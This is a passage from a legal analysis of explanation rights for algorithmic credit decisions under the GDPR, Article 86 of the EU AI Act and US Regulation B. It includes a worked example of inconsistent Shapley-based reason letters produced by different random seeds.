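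In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the agency's real assessment differed from the score it had sent CK, it had to explain how it reached the real one. A clear or repeatable explanation of some other calculation would not be enough. A similar problem arises when a lender decides with one version of a model and explains another.

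The explanation must also be concise and intelligible. The Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. A large model's full arithmetic would therefore not satisfy the GDPR, however faithful it is.

The Court suggested that a simpler explanation might be enough, one that tells the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Alice's lender could tell her, for example, that it would have approved the same loan over 24 months instead of 48. As with other counterfactual explanations, several such statements may be true at once, and the judgment does not address consistency between them.

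In CK's case, the Austrian court asked whether people must receive enough information to check for themselves that an explanation is accurate. The Court of Justice answered by describing an explanation that the person can understand, which may be less than CK wanted. If a company objects that further information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to a regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake was incompatible with this balancing. A judge or regulator in the EU may therefore see material that the applicant never does, whereas in Houston the problem was that the teachers could not test their scores themselves.

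### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It applies when someone bases a decision about a person on output from a *high-risk* AI system, a category that includes most systems for assessing creditworthiness. The person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, the Article 86 right covers decisions in which a human took part. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

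A false account of the main elements of a decision could hardly be meaningful, even though the article doesn't use the word "accurate". The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This also suggests that they should be accurate, since Alice can't usefully contest a reason that had nothing to do with her refusal. The article doesn't require a second explanation to match the first.

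The right in Article 86 formally applies now. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original start date as 2 August 2026. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case, explains that an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force a week before that date. That law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as credit scoring. The postponement doesn't mention Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, and *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, confirms that the general date of 2 August 2026 did not change.

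In practice, few people may be able to use Article 86 yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part of Chapter III. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in service before Chapter III applies, unless they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". For a credit model, Chapter III presumably applies from 2 December 2027, and any model in use in December 2026 entered service before that date. On a literal reading, a private lender could answer an Article 86 request today by saying that the Act doesn't yet cover its model. This is an inference from the wording, and a court might give more weight to the fact that legislators didn't postpone Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

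### Giving reasons and treating like cases alike

Public bodies often have wider duties than private lenders. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the Union's institutions to give reasons for their decisions and guarantees equality before the law. In the US, a court can set aside a federal agency's decision as arbitrary if the agency fails to explain it or treats similar cases differently without a good reason.

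These are the closest the law comes to a duty of consistency, but they mainly concern how an authority decides, not how it words its explanations. If an agency refuses two people with identical files and gives them different reasons, it has still decided their cases alike. The conflicting reasons could hurt the agency in court as a practical matter, though not under a separate legal rule, because each applicant could cite the other's letter as evidence that the agency doesn't know why it refused them.

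The US Constitution is even less help. One kind of equal-protection claim requires that the government *intentionally* treated someone differently from people in a similar situation, without any rational basis. If two applicants got different reasons because of a random-number generator, the difference would probably not count as intentional. The Houston teachers also brought an equal-protection claim over an alleged policy of adjusting supervisors' ratings to match the algorithm's scores, but it failed.

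In the US, private lenders have a limited duty to be consistent because of the ban on discrimination. Regulation B forbids a lender to treat an applicant less favourably because of characteristics such as race, sex or age, and this covers all their dealings over the application. If a lender's letters gave men advice that was easy to follow and women useless advice, this would probably be unlawful even if every reason were true. Random differences between letters wouldn't break the rule if they were unrelated to a protected characteristic.

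### Which of Alice's two letters is lawful?

The reasons on Alice's first list were the amount of credit, her existing credit lines and the duration of the loan. Those on the second were her savings, her checking account and her credit history. Neither Regulation B nor its commentary covers software that gives different reasons on different runs, so the answer has to be inferred from the general rules.

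The model uses all six factors, so neither letter names something that it ignored altogether. The question is whether a letter leaves out a principal reason. To answer it, the lender needs a better calculation than either run. With 16 features it can compute exact Shapley values, using either everyone who applied or everyone who just passed as the background. Assuming that this counts as a permitted method, there are several possible results:

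| Result of the exact calculation | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|
| Credit amount, credit lines and duration clearly matter most | Probably lawful | Probably unlawful, because it omits all three |
| Savings, checking account and duration clearly matter most | Probably unlawful, because it omits two of them | Probably unlawful, because it omits duration |
| All six matter about equally | Doubtful, because it omits three | Doubtful, because it omits three |

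In the first case, the same software, used in the same way, produced one lawful letter and one unlawful one. In the second, both letters are defective, so choosing between them would not help. The third is the hardest, because each letter omits factors that counted as much as those it lists. The lender could list all six, since the CFPB discourages more than four reasons but doesn't forbid them. A tie-breaking rule would be riskier, because the commentary doesn't allow a lender to omit a principal reason to shorten the letter.

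The lender might struggle to defend a bad letter by saying that the other run used an equally valid method. The commentary accepts different methods, but each compares the applicant with a definite group, and a random sample of 100 people only estimates such a group. If the estimate is so rough that every reason on the list changes, it is hard to describe the result as substantially similar to that of the full calculation.

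Fixing the seed would not correct the defect. If the seed gives the first list and the exact calculation contradicts it, the letter still omits a principal reason. The letter was already lawful if the calculation supports that list.

Fixing a seed might not even help the lender excuse the mistake. Regulation B excuses an inadvertent error only if the lender shows that it occurred despite "procedures reasonably adapted to avoid such errors". Fixing a seed isn't such a procedure, because it doesn't change the chance of a wrong letter. Trying ten seeds before sending the letter, or calculating the exact values, would be much better evidence of care. A lender that had seen other seeds produce different reasons, and then kept the seed it preferred, could hardly call the error inadvertent.

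The result would be similar under the GDPR. Alice can ask about the decision more than once, at reasonable intervals, so a lender that reran its software for each request might send her both lists. No provision expressly forbids that, but the right is meant to help her understand the decision or contest it, and two lists with nothing in common would do little to help her do either. Sending the same list twice would look better, but the lender would still have to show that the list described the procedure it actually applied.

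A recorded seed has some legal use as evidence. US lenders generally have to keep the application and the statement of reasons for 25 months after notifying a consumer, and a stored copy is enough to satisfy that rule. But if a public agency had refused Alice and relied on the software's reasons at a hearing, she could argue from the Houston case that she needed the means to test them. The saved model, data and seed would then serve the same purpose as the missing urine samples. Her expert could use them to repeat the agency's calculation, and to run it with other seeds to see whether the reasons stayed the same.
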